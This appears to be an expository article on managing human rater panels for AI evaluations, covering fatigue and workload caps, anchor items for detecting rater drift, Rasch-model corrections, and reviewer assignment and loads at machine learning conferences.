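Many studies report that people make worse or lazier decisions after making many of them, an idea known as decision fatigue. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* includes an analysis of 605,835 earnings forecasts, in which financial analysts were less accurate when they issued many in a day. But analysts may issue the most forecasts on days of unusual news, when forecasting is harder anyway.

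Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, tested the idea more strictly. They fixed their hypotheses and analysis before examining how Swedish nurses judged the urgency of telephone calls. They compared nurses near the end of a shift with nurses who had just started an overlapping one, and calls before breaks with calls after them. They expected tired nurses to fall back on their usual rating and to rate calls as more urgent. In every main test, the data were more than 22 times as likely if fatigue had no effect as if it had the predicted one. The study did not measure whether the ratings were correct, so tired nurses could still have made more mistakes, rating some calls too urgent and others not urgent enough.

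Breaks have a clearer effect on how tired people feel than on how well they judge. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2023), in *Take a break*, had 45 breast screeners read 40 cases, which took 106 minutes on average. The 21 who had a break reported average fatigue of 33%, compared with 44% for the others. The full paper, also called *Take a break*, found no significant difference in accuracy, but a group of this size could easily miss a small difference. Breaks are cheap, and reducing raters' fatigue is reason enough to offer them.

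These studies give good reason to avoid overnight work and shifts of ten hours or more, but little reason to think that a rater becomes unreliable after three hours. Health ratings take ten minutes and require careful reading, whereas half the mammograms took 36 seconds or less, so the two tasks are only loosely comparable. An evaluator would find it hard to settle within one study whether raters become less reliable during the day. If raters made errors on 10% of answers early in the day and 15% late in the day, the evaluator would need nearly 700 answers with known scores at each time to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Together, those answers would make up more than half of the health study's 2,400 ratings.

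### A legal limit on slides

American law limits the daily workload of cytology screeners, who examine cell samples such as Pap smears for signs of cancer. According to Roberson's (2012) public comment to a federal advisory committee, a laboratory's technical supervisor sets each screener a personal limit based on performance and reassesses it at least every six months. Nobody may examine more than 100 slides in 24 hours, and laboratories must not treat that number as a target. Screeners must spread the 100 slides over at least eight hours, an average of at least 4.8 minutes each.

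The personal limit is based on evidence about the individual, but the ceiling of 100 is harder to justify as a measure of what people can do because it varies with the technology and the regulator. CAP Today's *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* reports that the ceiling predates devices that direct the screener to selected parts of a slide. When US regulators approved the first such device in 2003, they allowed 200 slides a day. They later counted a slide as half if the screener viewed only the selected areas, one if the screener reviewed all of it, and one and a half for both. For this kind of screening, CAP Today published a recommendation that laboratories average no more than 70 slides per screener per day. New York's proposed standards (Wadsworth Center, August 2026) would set a ceiling of 80 gynecologic slides, or six minutes each.

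An AI evaluator could use the same method of starting all raters below a common ceiling, checking their work, and setting each rater's limit from the results, but has no reason to copy these numbers. Weighting items is also sensible, because a ten-page report should count more toward a cap than a two-line answer. In Palermo's data, differences between the students' answers accounted for 22% of the variation in accuracy, and differences between raters for only 3%.

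The federal limit also applies across all the laboratories where a screener works. An evaluator's cap covers only one project, so a freelancer who stops after three hours may go on to rate for another company. The evaluator can ask about other work but can rarely check the answer.

### Distressing material

A limit on hours may not protect people who have to read violent or abusive material. Red-teamers may spend a day trying to make a model describe child abuse or encourage suicide, and raters then have to judge what it produced. The fatigue studies measured accuracy and tiredness, not distress, so they don't show how much of this work a person can safely do.

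The evaluator can at least count such items separately. Suppose that 60 of the 1,200 health answers discuss self-harm and each is rated twice, making 120 ratings. Under random assignment, the 20 raters would average six each, but some would have more, and several might fall on the same day. A limit of one a day would prevent this and still allow each rater 15 over 15 days. Even if half the panel declined these answers, the other ten raters would have only 12 each. The limit of one a day is arbitrary, and some people may find even one too many.

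The right to refuse to rate an answer is of little use if raters lose money by refusing. A rater who earns $5 per rating loses $5 for each skipped answer unless the evaluator pays for it anyway or supplies another. Evaluators should also tell raters what kind of material to expect before they accept the work, and let them stop later without giving a reason.

If the people most disturbed by an answer decline to rate it, those who remain may judge it less harmful than the full panel would have, so the evaluator should report how many raters declined each kind of item. Rotation, in which raters alternate between distressing and ordinary work, reduces each person's exposure but spreads it over more people. To reduce total exposure, the evaluator has to collect fewer ratings of distressing items, for example by asking for a second opinion only when the first rater is unsure.

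### What a cap costs

A cap on daily hours delays the result. Ten health raters with 240 ratings each would finish on the seventh working day if they worked six hours a day, but on the fourteenth if they worked three. The evaluator can make up the time by adding raters, but each one needs training. If training and the trial batch take four paid hours at $30 an hour, ten more raters cost $1,200, or 10% of the $12,000 that the ratings cost.

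Raters with smaller loads also get less practice. *Does the Time Between Scoring Sessions Impact Scoring Accuracy?* (Finn, Wendler and colleagues, 2018) found that people scoring essays for an American graduate admissions test, the GRE, were less accurate after longer gaps between sessions. Practice may matter less once raters are trained. In *The influence of training and experience on rater performance* (2016), 20 experienced English teachers scored spoken answers before training and in three sessions of 100 answers afterwards. Training improved their agreement with each other and with trusted scores, but further experience seemed to change their scoring little.

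Short sessions have a drawback if people need time to settle in. The mammogram readers raised more false alarms at the start of a session than later on, and even a 20-minute break partly undid this improvement. It is therefore better for a health rater with 120 answers to do 18 a day for about a week than eight a day for three weeks. *Examining the Calibration Process for Raters of the GRE General Test* gives some support for this, since the effect of checking 46 raters against the scoring standard lasted for at least three scoring days.

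### Why students review only three to five papers

The recommended loads for student peer grading are much smaller. *Optimizing Peer Grading* (Paul, Shah and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 87 studies and found that three reviews per student was the most common arrangement and three to five the usual recommendation. Many of the studies warned that students who had to do more than five might lose interest or rush. Adding reviewers also brings diminishing gains in accuracy. In one study, errors fell sharply between one and four reviewers per submission, moderately between four and six, and very little after that.

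These numbers don't transfer to paid raters. When every student submits one paper and reviews k others, each paper also receives k reviews, and Paul and colleagues use one number for both. In the health study, each answer receives two ratings, while each rater may give 240. Students also review without pay, alongside their own coursework. Much of the support for a limit of five comes from recommendations and students' opinions of their workload, rather than experiments with different loads.

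### Combining the two caps in the health study

If the health raters work three hours a day at six ratings an hour, each can do 3 × 6 × 15 = 270 ratings in the 15 days. Three hours is a cautious assumption given the evidence from exam scoring, but clinicians with other jobs may not have more time. Nine raters would have enough time for all 2,400 ratings, but the 10% cap limits each to 240, so the study needs at least ten.

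| Hours per day | Working days | Ratings each rater has time for | Load allowed under both limits | Minimum number of raters |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 15 | 180 | 180 | 14 |
| 3 | 15 | 270 | 240 | 10 |
| 6 | 15 | 540 | 240 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 180 | 180 | 14 |

Raters would finish sooner if they worked longer days, but the panel would still need at least ten people. The 10% cap is the stricter limit whenever raters work more than two hours and 40 minutes a day for 15 days.

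If one of ten raters drops out, the other nine can't take on the extra ratings, because they will already be at the cap. With eleven, each starts with about 218 ratings, and if one drops out, the other ten can take over all of that person's ratings.

The planned panel of 20 is safer and gives a more precise comparison. Each rater does 120 ratings in 20 hours. Under the earlier assumptions, the standard error of the difference between the chatbots is about 0.14 points with ten raters and 0.10 with 20. More ratings from the same ten people could not reduce it to 0.10, because their differing preferences between the chatbots alone contribute 0.13. The larger panel is probably worth the additional $1,200 for training if the evaluator can find ten more suitable people in time.

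## Keeping a panel's standards the same over time

Suppose that the health evaluator repeats the study six months later with a newer chatbot and a partly new panel. Raters score each answer from 0 to 100. The first panel gave the old chatbot an average of 70, and the second gives the new chatbot 72. The chatbots may have improved, the returning raters may have become more lenient (drift), or the new members may have different standards from the people they replaced. Any mixture of these could produce the same two points, because

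change in average score = change in quality − change in the panel's severity

| What happened | Change in quality | Change in severity | Change in score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The new chatbot is slightly better | +2 | 0 | +2 |
| The returning raters became more lenient | 0 | −2 | +2 |
| The new chatbot is much better, but the new members are harsh | +6 | +4 | +2 |

More ratings of the new chatbot would not show which row is true. Normalising each rater's scores within each study would make things worse, since it would give both chatbots the same average.

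Reusing the 600 prompts does not help either, because the answers to them are new. School testing has the same difficulty. In *The Effect of Year-to-Year Rater Variation on IRT Linking*, Yen, Ochieng and colleagues show that rater severity affected statewide reading and writing scores, and warn that such variation can make human-scored questions unsuitable for linking one year's test to another's. To distinguish a change in the panel's standards from a change in the chatbots, the evaluator needs some of the same raters or some of the same answers in both studies.

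### An agent that seemed not to improve

Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, describe a case in which adding a new rater hid an improvement. The recruitment firm micro1 uses an AI agent to conduct job interviews. From March to August 2026, reviewers scored 2,611 recordings of these interviews in 14 batches, on nine aspects such as audio quality and delays in responding. Reviewer A worked on every batch, alone until late May, when Reviewer B joined and took about half of each batch.

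B scored the same batches 0.79 standard deviations lower than A did. After adjusting for who did the scoring, Zhang and Esposito found that scores rose by 0.102 standard deviations a month. The unadjusted average rose by only 0.002 a month over the same period because B scored lower. Between 9 May and 10 August, the adjusted scores rose by 0.48, but B's arrival lowered the unadjusted average by 0.34.

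This adjustment was possible only because reviewers A and B worked on the same batches for three months. If B had replaced A with no overlap, B's harsher scores would have looked like a decline in the agent's performance. A's scores alone also show an improvement, of 0.124 a month, so the result does not depend entirely on the adjustment.

This depends on A's standards staying the same. If A and B both became more lenient over the summer, the agent would seem to improve even if it hadn't, and nobody rescored old recordings to check. The mix of interviews also changed, with software jobs rising from 17% to 27% of the total between March and May. Customer complaints give some independent evidence of improvement, since support tickets about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical problems. The paper is preliminary, covers one company, and bases its main adjustment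 on a comparison of just two people, but it shows that the effect of changing raters can be as large as the improvement an evaluator is looking for.

### Anchor items, step by step

Anchor items are old answers that a later panel rates again. Their quality cannot have changed, so any overall change in their scores must come from the panel or the conditions in which it works. The procedure has five steps:

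1. At the end of the first study, the evaluator saves a random sample of answers with their scores, the instructions and the rubric.
2. In the second study, the evaluator mixes these answers unlabelled among the new ones, in the same format. Each rater receives anchors in proportion to his or her load, from the first day to the last.
3. The evaluator subtracts each anchor's new score from its old score and averages the differences. If the old panel gave the anchors 70 and the new panel gives them 66, the new panel is 4 points harsher.
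4. The evaluator adds the 4 points to the new chatbot's score, so its 72 becomes 76 on the old scale.
5. The evaluator publishes both figures, together with the number of anchors and the uncertainty of the correction.

The whole panel needs to rate the anchors because the correction is accurate only for the people who rated them. If five unusually harsh raters judged all the anchors, the evaluator would add too many points to everyone else's scores.

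Evaluators can also use anchors to distinguish drift from a change in membership. Suppose that 15 of the 20 raters return and their average for the anchors falls from 70 to 69, while the five newcomers average 57. If all raters have equal loads, the panel's average is 66. Most of the change comes from the newcomers, since the returning raters have drifted by only one point. The correction is 4 points whatever the cause, but the evaluator now knows which raters to retrain.

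#### How many anchors

The correction is only an estimate, because the two panels' scores for a single answer may differ by far more than 4 points. If these differences have a standard deviation of 20, the standard error of the correction is 20 / √n for n anchors:

| Anchors | Standard error | 95% margin of error |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 50 | 2.8 | 5.5 |
| 200 | 1.4 | 2.8 |

With 200 anchors, but not with 50, the evaluator can rule out that the two panels are equally strict. Rating the 200 anchors once each takes 33 hours and costs $1,000.

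Rating more of the new chatbot's answers reduces the error in the corrected score much less than rating more anchors. If the new answers' scores also have a standard deviation of 20, the average of 600 has a standard error of 0.8. Combined with the error from 50 anchors, this gives the corrected score of 76 a standard error of 2.9. Doubling the new answers to 1,200 would leave it at about 2.9, while increasing the anchors to 200 would reduce it to 1.6.

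#### Which answers to choose

It is tempting to use the best old answers as anchors, since they make good examples. But an answer with a very high score has usually had some luck with its raters, and its next score will tend to be lower. Suppose that two equally strict panels both average 70, with the same spread of scores, and that their scores for the same answers have a correlation of 0.6. If the evaluator picks anchors that averaged 85 the first time, the second panel will give them about

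70 + 0.6 × (85 − 70) = 79

and will look 6 points harsher than it is. Anchors that averaged 55 would make the same panel look 6 points too lenient.

*Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025) gives an example from exam scoring in which the choice of which old answers to rescore is enough to make the new scorers seem harsher than the original ones, more lenient or no different. Rescoring a random sample avoids this problem. However, if only 3% of the answers are harmful, a random sample of 200 will contain about six harmful ones, which may be too few for the evaluator.

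In that case, the evaluator can use a comparison that Donoghue and Sgammato recommend, which requires two ratings of each answer from the original panel. The evaluator takes all the answers that received the same first rating and compares their original second ratings with the new ones. If answers with a first rating of 85 averaged 79 on their original second rating, a new average of 79 does not indicate drift. In simulations with 50 to 1,000 rescored answers, Donoghue and Sgammato found that this approach was effective and that the usual comparison of old and new averages was not. The health study already has two ratings per answer.

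### When a constant correction fails

Adding 4 points to every score assumes that the new panel is equally harsh on all answers. Suppose half the anchors are poor answers, which both panels score 50, and half are good answers, which the old panel scored 90 and the new one scores 82. The averages are still 70 and 66. But if a later chatbot produces only answers like the good ones, the new panel will give it 82 and the evaluator will correct this to 86, although the old panel would have given it 90. The evaluator should therefore compare the panels separately on poor, middling and good anchors.

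Sachdeva and Boudol had a similar problem when they compared how people and language models rate hateful comments. They shifted one scale by a constant to match the other on a question about sentiment. Milder questions, such as those about respect and insults, then had similar spacing on both scales. Questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide were much further apart for the models, so no single constant could align the scales.

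A reviewer's severity can also differ from one question on a form to another. In the interview study, reviewer B was 1.40 standard deviations harsher than A about delays, but only 0.13 harsher about the structure of the conversation. B was also less likely than A to report a critical failure. Zhang and Esposito suggest that reviewers differ more when they judge a matter of degree, such as how long a pause is too long, than when they record an event, such as a frozen video. A health evaluator who scores clarity and medical accuracy separately should also correct each score separately for reviewer severity.

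Anchors cannot correct for features they do not contain. If the old chatbots wrote three paragraphs and the new one produces a table with links, the anchors do not show how the panel reacts to tables. They also contain little information about excellent answers if all the old chatbots were mediocre.

The new panel is sometimes right to be harsher, for example because medical guidelines have changed since the first study. Correcting its ratings would then restore an outdated standard. Donoghue and Sgammato note that exam organisations sometimes have to treat a reused question as a new one, or drop it. The health evaluator can do something similar by having the new panel rate the old chatbot's answers under the new guidelines and starting a new scale from those ratings. This costs more than using 200 anchors, but it compares the two chatbots under one standard.

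### One rater in the many-facet Rasch model

The many-facet Rasch model, which Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish used to adjust ratings of news summaries, can handle some of these problems. It sets the log-odds of score k over the score just below it to θ − δ − ρ − τₖ, where θ is the quality of the answer, δ is the strictness of the question, ρ is the severity of the rater and τₖ is the height of the step between the two scores. To link two panels, the evaluator keeps θ for the anchors at the values from the first study and estimates ρ for the new raters. Sachdeva and Boudol used this method to place language models on a scale they had built from human ratings.

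Suppose a new health rater uses a five-point scale, δ is 0, and the four steps are at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. For an anchor with a quality of 1, a typical rater (severity 0) has log-odds of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 of choosing a 4 over a 3, which makes a 4 about 1.65 times as likely as a 3. The same calculation for every step gives probabilities of 0.5%, 6%, 26%, 42% and 26% for scores 1 to 5, and an average score of 3.87.

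The new rater averages only 3.00 across many anchors of this quality, which corresponds to a severity of 1 in the model. At that severity, the log-odds of a 4 over a 3 fall to −0.5. The next table shows the average scores the model predicts at the same severity for answers of other qualities.

| Quality of the answer | Typical rater | New rater | Difference |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 3.87 | 3.00 | 0.87 |
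| 2 | 4.48 | 3.87 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 4.79 | 4.48 | 0.31 |

If the new rater gives a set of equally good answers an average of 4.48, the Rasch model estimates their quality at 3 on its own scale, and a typical rater would have given them an average of 4.79. Adding a constant correction of 0.87 would give 5.35, which is impossible on a five-point scale. The Rasch correction is smaller near the top of the scale because even a harsh rater gives excellent answers mostly 5s.

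The model is useful only if it describes the ratings reasonably well. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits the same equation to ratings of summaries. It compares the predicted ratings with the actual ones and checks that raters used all five scores. The basic model assumes each rater is equally severe on every question, so a rater like reviewer B needs a separate severity for each question.

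It also assumes that severity stays constant over time. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) points out that raters may change during an assessment and that earlier answers may influence their scores for later ones. In the interview study, the gap between A and B varied from 0.53 to 0.90 standard deviations over nine batches, a wider range than chance would easily explain. An evaluator can estimate severity separately for each week, but only if raters receive enough anchors in each one.

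### Calibration sessions and hidden checks

Calibration sessions try to prevent differences in scoring, whereas anchors and the Rasch model correct scores after raters have given them. Raters should first score the same few answers separately, so that the most confident person does not decide for everyone. They then compare their scores with the agreed score for each answer and discuss where they departed from the rubric. *Examining the Calibration Process for Raters of the GRE General Test* treats calibration as a form of quality control against drift during a scoring period and between periods.

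The evaluator should not use anchors in these sessions. If raters learn that the agreed score for an anchor is 70, they will probably give it 70 when they see it again, even if they remain 4 points harsher on everything else. The evaluator would then see no difference in the anchor scores and would not correct the other scores.

Hidden items with known answers check individual raters during the study. Unlike an anchor, which needs only an earlier score, a hidden item needs a correct one, such as "harmful" for an answer that recommends a fatal dose. Suppose that a good rater judges 90% of such items correctly and a careless one 70%, and that the evaluator speaks to anyone who makes too many mistakes:

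| Hidden items per rater | Mistakes that prompt a conversation | Good raters flagged | Careless raters flagged |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 3 or more | 7% | 62% |
| 20 | 5 or more | 4% | 76% |

If 20 good raters each score ten hidden items, the check will wrongly flag one or two raters on average, so a flag is a reason to talk to the rater, not to dismiss them. The check also misses drift on borderline answers, because hidden items have undisputed scores, and answers with undisputed scores are rarely borderline.

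Hidden items work best for catching simple misunderstandings. In *Exposía*, Zyska, Rozovskaya and colleagues (2026) had instructors grade computer science students' research proposals on 36 criteria, one of which was whether the proposal included its metadata. Every proposal did, and all the disagreements on this one came from a single grader who had misunderstood the check. A few hidden items could have revealed this on the first day.

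### Replacing raters

When raters leave, their replacements are often whoever is free. In *Exposía*, two groups of instructors graded the same 55 draft proposals, one during the semester and the other after it. During the semester, junior instructors (master's students) graded 43 of the drafts. Afterwards, much of the teaching staff was no longer available. Juniors graded only eight drafts, and doctoral researchers graded the other 47.

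The later group was harsher on some criteria. Its scores for how well a proposal explained the problem it addressed were 0.309 points lower on average, on a scale from 0 to 2, even though both groups graded the same drafts. Seniority may not be the reason, because Zyska and colleagues had told only the first group to resolve doubts in the student's favour. The first group had also attended weekly calibration sessions, while the second had a recorded video and a discussion with experienced graders. If the first group had graded only the drafts and the second only the final versions, students would have seemed to improve less on this criterion than they really did.

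Replacing raters a few at a time makes such changes easier to measure. The health evaluator could replace five of the 20 raters in each round and have new and returning raters judge some of the same answers. The whole panel would be new after four rounds, but every round would have included experienced raters. Zhang and Esposito recommend giving part of every batch to two raters and keeping at least one rater the same across all batches.

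Small errors can accumulate over these rounds. If the evaluator links each panel only to the one before, and each link has a standard error of 1.4 points, four links have a combined standard error of 1.4 × √4 = 2.8 points. Using the original anchors in every round keeps the standard error at 1.4. The original anchors can also reveal drift that returning raters share, which comparisons within the current panel cannot.

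A new version of a model judge is also a new rater. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tests AI essay scorers for changes in severity between versions, among other rater effects. A judge that never changes could in principle provide a fixed standard. *Using Automated Scoring as a Trend Score* (Trapani, Bridgeman and Breyer, 2014) evaluates an automated essay scorer for a similar purpose on the GRE. But a company can update a model without changing its name, as Zhang and Esposito note, so the evaluator would need a copy that nobody else can alter. Even an unaltered judge may assess an unfamiliar style of answer differently from people.

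### How long training lasts

In *Developing Consistency Among Undergraduate Graders Scoring Open-Ended Statistics Tasks*, Beckman, Burke and colleagues (2024) followed four students at Penn State for ten weeks. On the first day, the students and an instructor scored 63 people's answers to four statistics questions, using a model solution and spoken guidance. After several days of training, they scored a new set of answers with a detailed rubric, and they scored that set again in week 10.

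Agreement among all five raters, measured by a version of Gwet's statistic for ordered scores, was 0.688 on the first day, 0.784 on the fifth and 0.778 in week 10. The table shows how well each student agreed with the instructor, measured by a form of kappa that penalises large differences more than small ones. The last column shows how well each student's scores after ten weeks matched their earlier scores for the same answers.

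| Student | Day 1 | Day 5 | Week 10 | Agreement with own earlier scores |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| E | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| F | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| G | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| H | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.74 |

Three of the four students improved in the first week. Only F improved noticeably after that, and that gain of 0.06 is small enough to be chance. H, the student who did not improve, had the most experience and began with the highest agreement.

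The training may not explain the early gain, since the students also had a better rubric by day 5. The results also don't show that the effects of training last without practice, because the students spent much of the following nine weeks scoring other statistics answers. Beckman and colleagues add that the students may have come to think alike after working together for so long. The results give evaluators a reason to spend money on a good rubric and a few days of training, and to expect little more from months of experience.

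The last column also shows that a panel's agreement can stay the same while its members' individual scores change. Group agreement hardly changed between day 5 and week 10, yet the students often gave the same answer a different score the second time. The instructor was not fully consistent either, with a kappa of 0.82 between the two sets of scores. Training can also change which raters are harshest. On one question, H gave the lowest average score on the first day and the highest on the fifth, while E went from highest to lowest. An evaluator who retrains a panel should therefore estimate every rater's severity again.

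A grader's standards can stay stable for much longer. Beckman and colleagues cite an experienced grader who rescored a set of answers after about seven years, with a kappa of 0.88 between the old and new scores. Breaks from scoring may matter more than the passage of time. Palermo found no overall loss of accuracy over successive days of scoring, but the GRE essay scorers did worse after longer gaps. A health panel that meets every six months should therefore recalibrate before each study, even if nobody has left.

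### The case against a fixed panel

Keeping the same 20 raters forever would avoid the trouble of changing them, but people who work together for years can develop shared habits that aren't in the rubric, such as marking down any answer that fails to recommend seeing a doctor. Their agreement will look excellent, while a new member who questions the habit will look like an outlier and may learn to adopt it in calibration sessions.

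Anchors protect less against drift in a long-standing panel than in a new one. A rater who has seen an answer in four previous studies may repeat the score from memory, which hides any drift. The evaluator needs enough anchors to use each one only a few times, and should have the panel rate replacements alongside the old anchors before retiring any.

Anchors can also leak to the companies whose models the panel will rate. If a company trains its next chatbot on the anchor prompts and their best answers, the chatbot will do better on those prompts than on similar ones. The anchors will still measure the panel's severity correctly, because the old answers have not changed. But the new chatbot's score will be too high if the study tests it on the same prompts. OpenAI has published the requests and reference files for 220 of the 1,320 GDPval tasks, which lets other researchers use them but also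 lets developers train on them. An evaluator can publish some prompts for inspection and keep others private for later comparisons.

Raters may become better at recognising a model by its style the longer they work on a panel. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge this risk in GDPval, where they removed labels from the work but left its style unchanged. OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Claude often wrote in the first person, so graders may have guessed which company's model produced a deliverable. GDPval does not report how often this happened or whether it affected the grades.

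Even a small preference for one company's chatbot could affect the results. If health raters recognise 40% of its answers and give each of those five extra points, the chatbot gains two points on average, which equals the difference between the scores of 70 and 72. Anchors would not reveal this preference if they came from older models with a different style. Rewriting all the answers in one style would hide their origin, but it would also change what the raters are judging.

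To test for recognition, the evaluator can ask raters, after they finish, to guess which of the two chatbots wrote each answer in a sample. With 200 guesses, chance alone would rarely produce more than 57% correct, so 65% would be good evidence that raters recognise the chatbots, though it would not prove that they favour one. To look for favouritism, the evaluator can compare the raters' scores with those of newcomers who have never seen either chatbot, using the anchors to allow for differences in severity. This is another reason to replace a few raters in each round. Familiarity is also a reason to rotate auditors.

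## How peer review chooses and loads its reviewers

In peer review, researchers judge other researchers' papers before a journal or conference publishes them. Large machine learning conferences such as NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR must find reviewers for many thousands of papers at once. Their organisers face many of the same staffing problems as AI evaluators, on a larger scale, and have tested some of their solutions in experiments.

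### Matching reviewers to papers

Conference software first scores how well each reviewer fits each paper, from 0 to 1. The score usually depends on how closely the paper resembles the reviewer's own work and whether the reviewer has bid for it (asked to review it). The software then assigns λ reviewers to every paper and at most μ papers to each reviewer. With n reviewers and m papers, this is possible only if nμ is at least mλ.

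Many assignments usually satisfy these limits, so the organisers need a rule for choosing among them. The most common rule is to maximise the total fit:

total fit = Σⱼ Σᵢ sᵢⱼ, summed over each paper j and the reviewers i assigned to it

where sᵢⱼ is the fit between reviewer i and paper j. Suppose that there are two papers and two reviewers, and that each reviewer takes one paper:

| | Paper 1 | Paper 2 |
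|---|---:|---:|
| Reviewer A | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Reviewer B | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Giving paper 1 to A and paper 2 to B produces the highest total, 1.1, but leaves paper 2 with a reviewer who knows almost nothing about its subject. Swapping the reviewers lowers the total to 1.0 but gives each paper a fit of 0.5. An organiser who wants to protect the worst-matched paper would choose the swap, because it maximises the smallest fit.

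Stelmakh, Shah and Singh argue in *PeerReview4All* (2018) that maximising the total fit between reviewers and papers harms unusual and interdisciplinary papers, because few reviewers fit them well. The widely used Toronto Paper Matching System does this, and they report that two other popular systems, EasyChair and HotCRP, also aim to maximise some kind of total. An assignment that gives the worst-off paper the best possible fit is much harder to compute, so their algorithm, also called PeerReview4All, looks for a good approximation.

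The algorithm permits pairs one at a time, starting with the best fit, until every paper can have a reviewer within the caps. In the example, it would permit A for paper 1, then A for paper 2 and B for paper 1. Both papers can now have a reviewer, so it stops before permitting B for paper 2. When papers need several reviewers, the algorithm tries securing one good reviewer for each paper, then two, and so on. It fills the remaining places each time and keeps the assignment that is best for the worst-off paper. It then fixes that paper's reviewers and repeats this for the others.

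Even this rule can give a paper poor reviewers, because it adds up the fit scores of everyone assigned. One expert with a fit of 0.9 and two people with a fit of 0 score higher than three people with a fit of 0.25 each. Organisers can avoid this by counting only the reviewers whose fit is above a threshold.

ICML 2020 assigned three reviewers to each paper and at most six papers to each reviewer, according to *A Novice-Reviewer Experiment to Address Scarcity of Qualified Reviewers in Large Conferences* (Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues, 2020). The conference tried to maximise the fit between reviewers and papers, with a constraint based on PeerReview4All to balance quality across papers. The 3,012 reviewers had 5.4 papers each on average, or 90% of the cap. With so little spare capacity, the best reviewer for a paper may already have six other papers.

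In the health study, assigning raters to maximise total fit could leave the few questions about pesticide poisoning to raters who know nothing about it. For a safety test, it is better to make the worst match between rater and prompt as good as possible, because a rare question may be the most dangerous one. Under either rule, the same person should judge both chatbots' answers to a prompt, so that the rater's severity cancels out of the comparison.

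### Who has to review

A conference's average load depends on the size of its reviewer pool:

average load = papers × reviews per paper / reviewers

Submissions to NeurIPS more than tripled from 9,122 in 2021 to 30,709 in 2026, according to *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026). At three reviews per paper, the 2026 conference needed about 92,000 reviews. Arbuzov and colleagues estimate that this work takes 184,000 hours, assuming two hours per review.

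To find enough people, conferences increasingly rely on reciprocal reviewers, authors who must review because they submitted a paper. ICLR and ICML require this, and so does ACL Rolling Review, a reviewing service that several computational linguistics conferences share. *Changes to reviewer volunteering requirement and incentives in May 2025 cycle* (2025) sets out ACL Rolling Review's rule.

| Venue | Who must review | Load | Qualifications |
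|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2027 | At least one qualified author of each paper, and every author of three or more papers | At least 3 papers, or at least 6 for authors of three or more | One accepted paper at a listed conference or journal |
| ICML 2026 | One qualified person for each paper, and authors of four or more papers | About 5 or 6 papers | Research experience equal to a second-year graduate student's, and two peer-reviewed papers as a primary author |
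| ACL Rolling Review, from May 2025 | Any qualified author whom the organisers select | About 4 papers expected | Two papers at the main ACL venues, and one more there or at a major AI venue |

All three allow some exemptions, for example for authors who already help to organise the reviewing.

From April 2024, ACL Rolling Review required at least one author of each paper to volunteer as a reviewer. Some large laboratories named the same senior researcher for all their papers, so they used far more reviews than they provided. In February 2025, the service began to require four reviews for each paper that a volunteer represented, up to 16 (*Changes to reviewing workload requirement starting from February cycle*, 2025). Large laboratories found this difficult to coordinate because not everyone in them knew about all the submissions. Three months later, the service began to draw on every qualified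 author instead.

The ICLR rule leaves a similar gap. If a paper needs three reviews and one of its authors writes three, those reviews offset the ones the paper needs. But if a professor submits ten papers with students who do not yet qualify, the papers need 30 reviews and the professor has to write only six.

Papers by newcomers may add no reviewers to the pool. ICLR found that about 20% of its 2026 submissions had no author among its reviewers or organisers. It rejected a quarter of these without review, and accepted the rest at about half the rate of other papers. For 2027, it lets each author submit only one paper that has no author qualified to review, and it limits every author to 20 papers. The organisers acknowledge that the one-paper limit may tempt qualified researchers to add their names to work they did not do.

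These limits may not reduce the load much. Fewer than 0.2% of ICLR authors had submitted more than 20 papers the year before. In a simulation by Arbuzov and colleagues, the limit on newcomers blocked 3.6% of papers and saved about 4% of reviewing hours. Authors in their first round led 76% of the blocked papers, although the simulation gave them the same range of ability as everyone else. The real effect depends on how authors respond, for example by adding a qualified colleague to the paper.

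### A maximum load that did not apply

ACL Rolling Review had to increase its reviewers' loads at short notice in May 2026. *An explanatory letter on the ARR May 2026 cycle* (2026) gives the numbers:

| | January 2026 | May 2026 | Increase |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Submissions | 10,518 | 17,087 | 62% |
| Qualified reviewers | 8,633 | 10,636 | 23% |
| Qualified area chairs, who oversee the reviewing | 1,415 | 1,424 | 1% |

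Assuming three reviews per paper, the average load rose from 3.7 papers to 4.8. The service lowered its qualifications for reviewers and gave more work to authors with several submissions, so some people's loads rose much more than the average.

Many of these authors had entered a low number on a form that asked for their maximum load. The organisers replied that the form covered only voluntary reviewing, not the reviews that authors owed for their own submissions. They apologised for not making this clear, but did not reduce anyone's compulsory load, because they could not find volunteers to take over the work. Authors who could not accept the load could withdraw their papers and resubmit them in the next cycle without the usual penalty.

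The form was confusing, and the service had also accepted the papers before it knew how many reviews their authors could provide, because checking the authors' qualifications takes several days after the deadline. The organisers could then keep to the declared maximums only by leaving some papers without enough reviewers.

An AI evaluator can calculate how many ratings its raters have time for before promising a result. At three hours a day, the 20 health raters can complete 5,400 ratings in 15 days. If a client wants 7,200, the evaluator needs 27 raters, fewer prompts or a later deadline. The evaluator should also specify in the raters' contracts whether their maximum workload includes training, repeat ratings and urgent extra work, so that everyone knows the exceptions before the study starts.

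### Does compulsion make reviews worse?

Zhong (2026), in *Want Better ML Reviews?*, calls fully compulsory reviewing a "slow-acting poison". He argues that some authors contributed only a specialised part of a paper and cannot judge most other papers, while unwilling reviewers will do just enough to protect their own submissions. Threats don't solve this, because organisers can prove that a reviewer submitted no review but can rarely prove that a review was careless. CVPR, a computer vision conference, punished irresponsible reviewers in 2025 by rejecting 19 papers it would otherwise have accepted.

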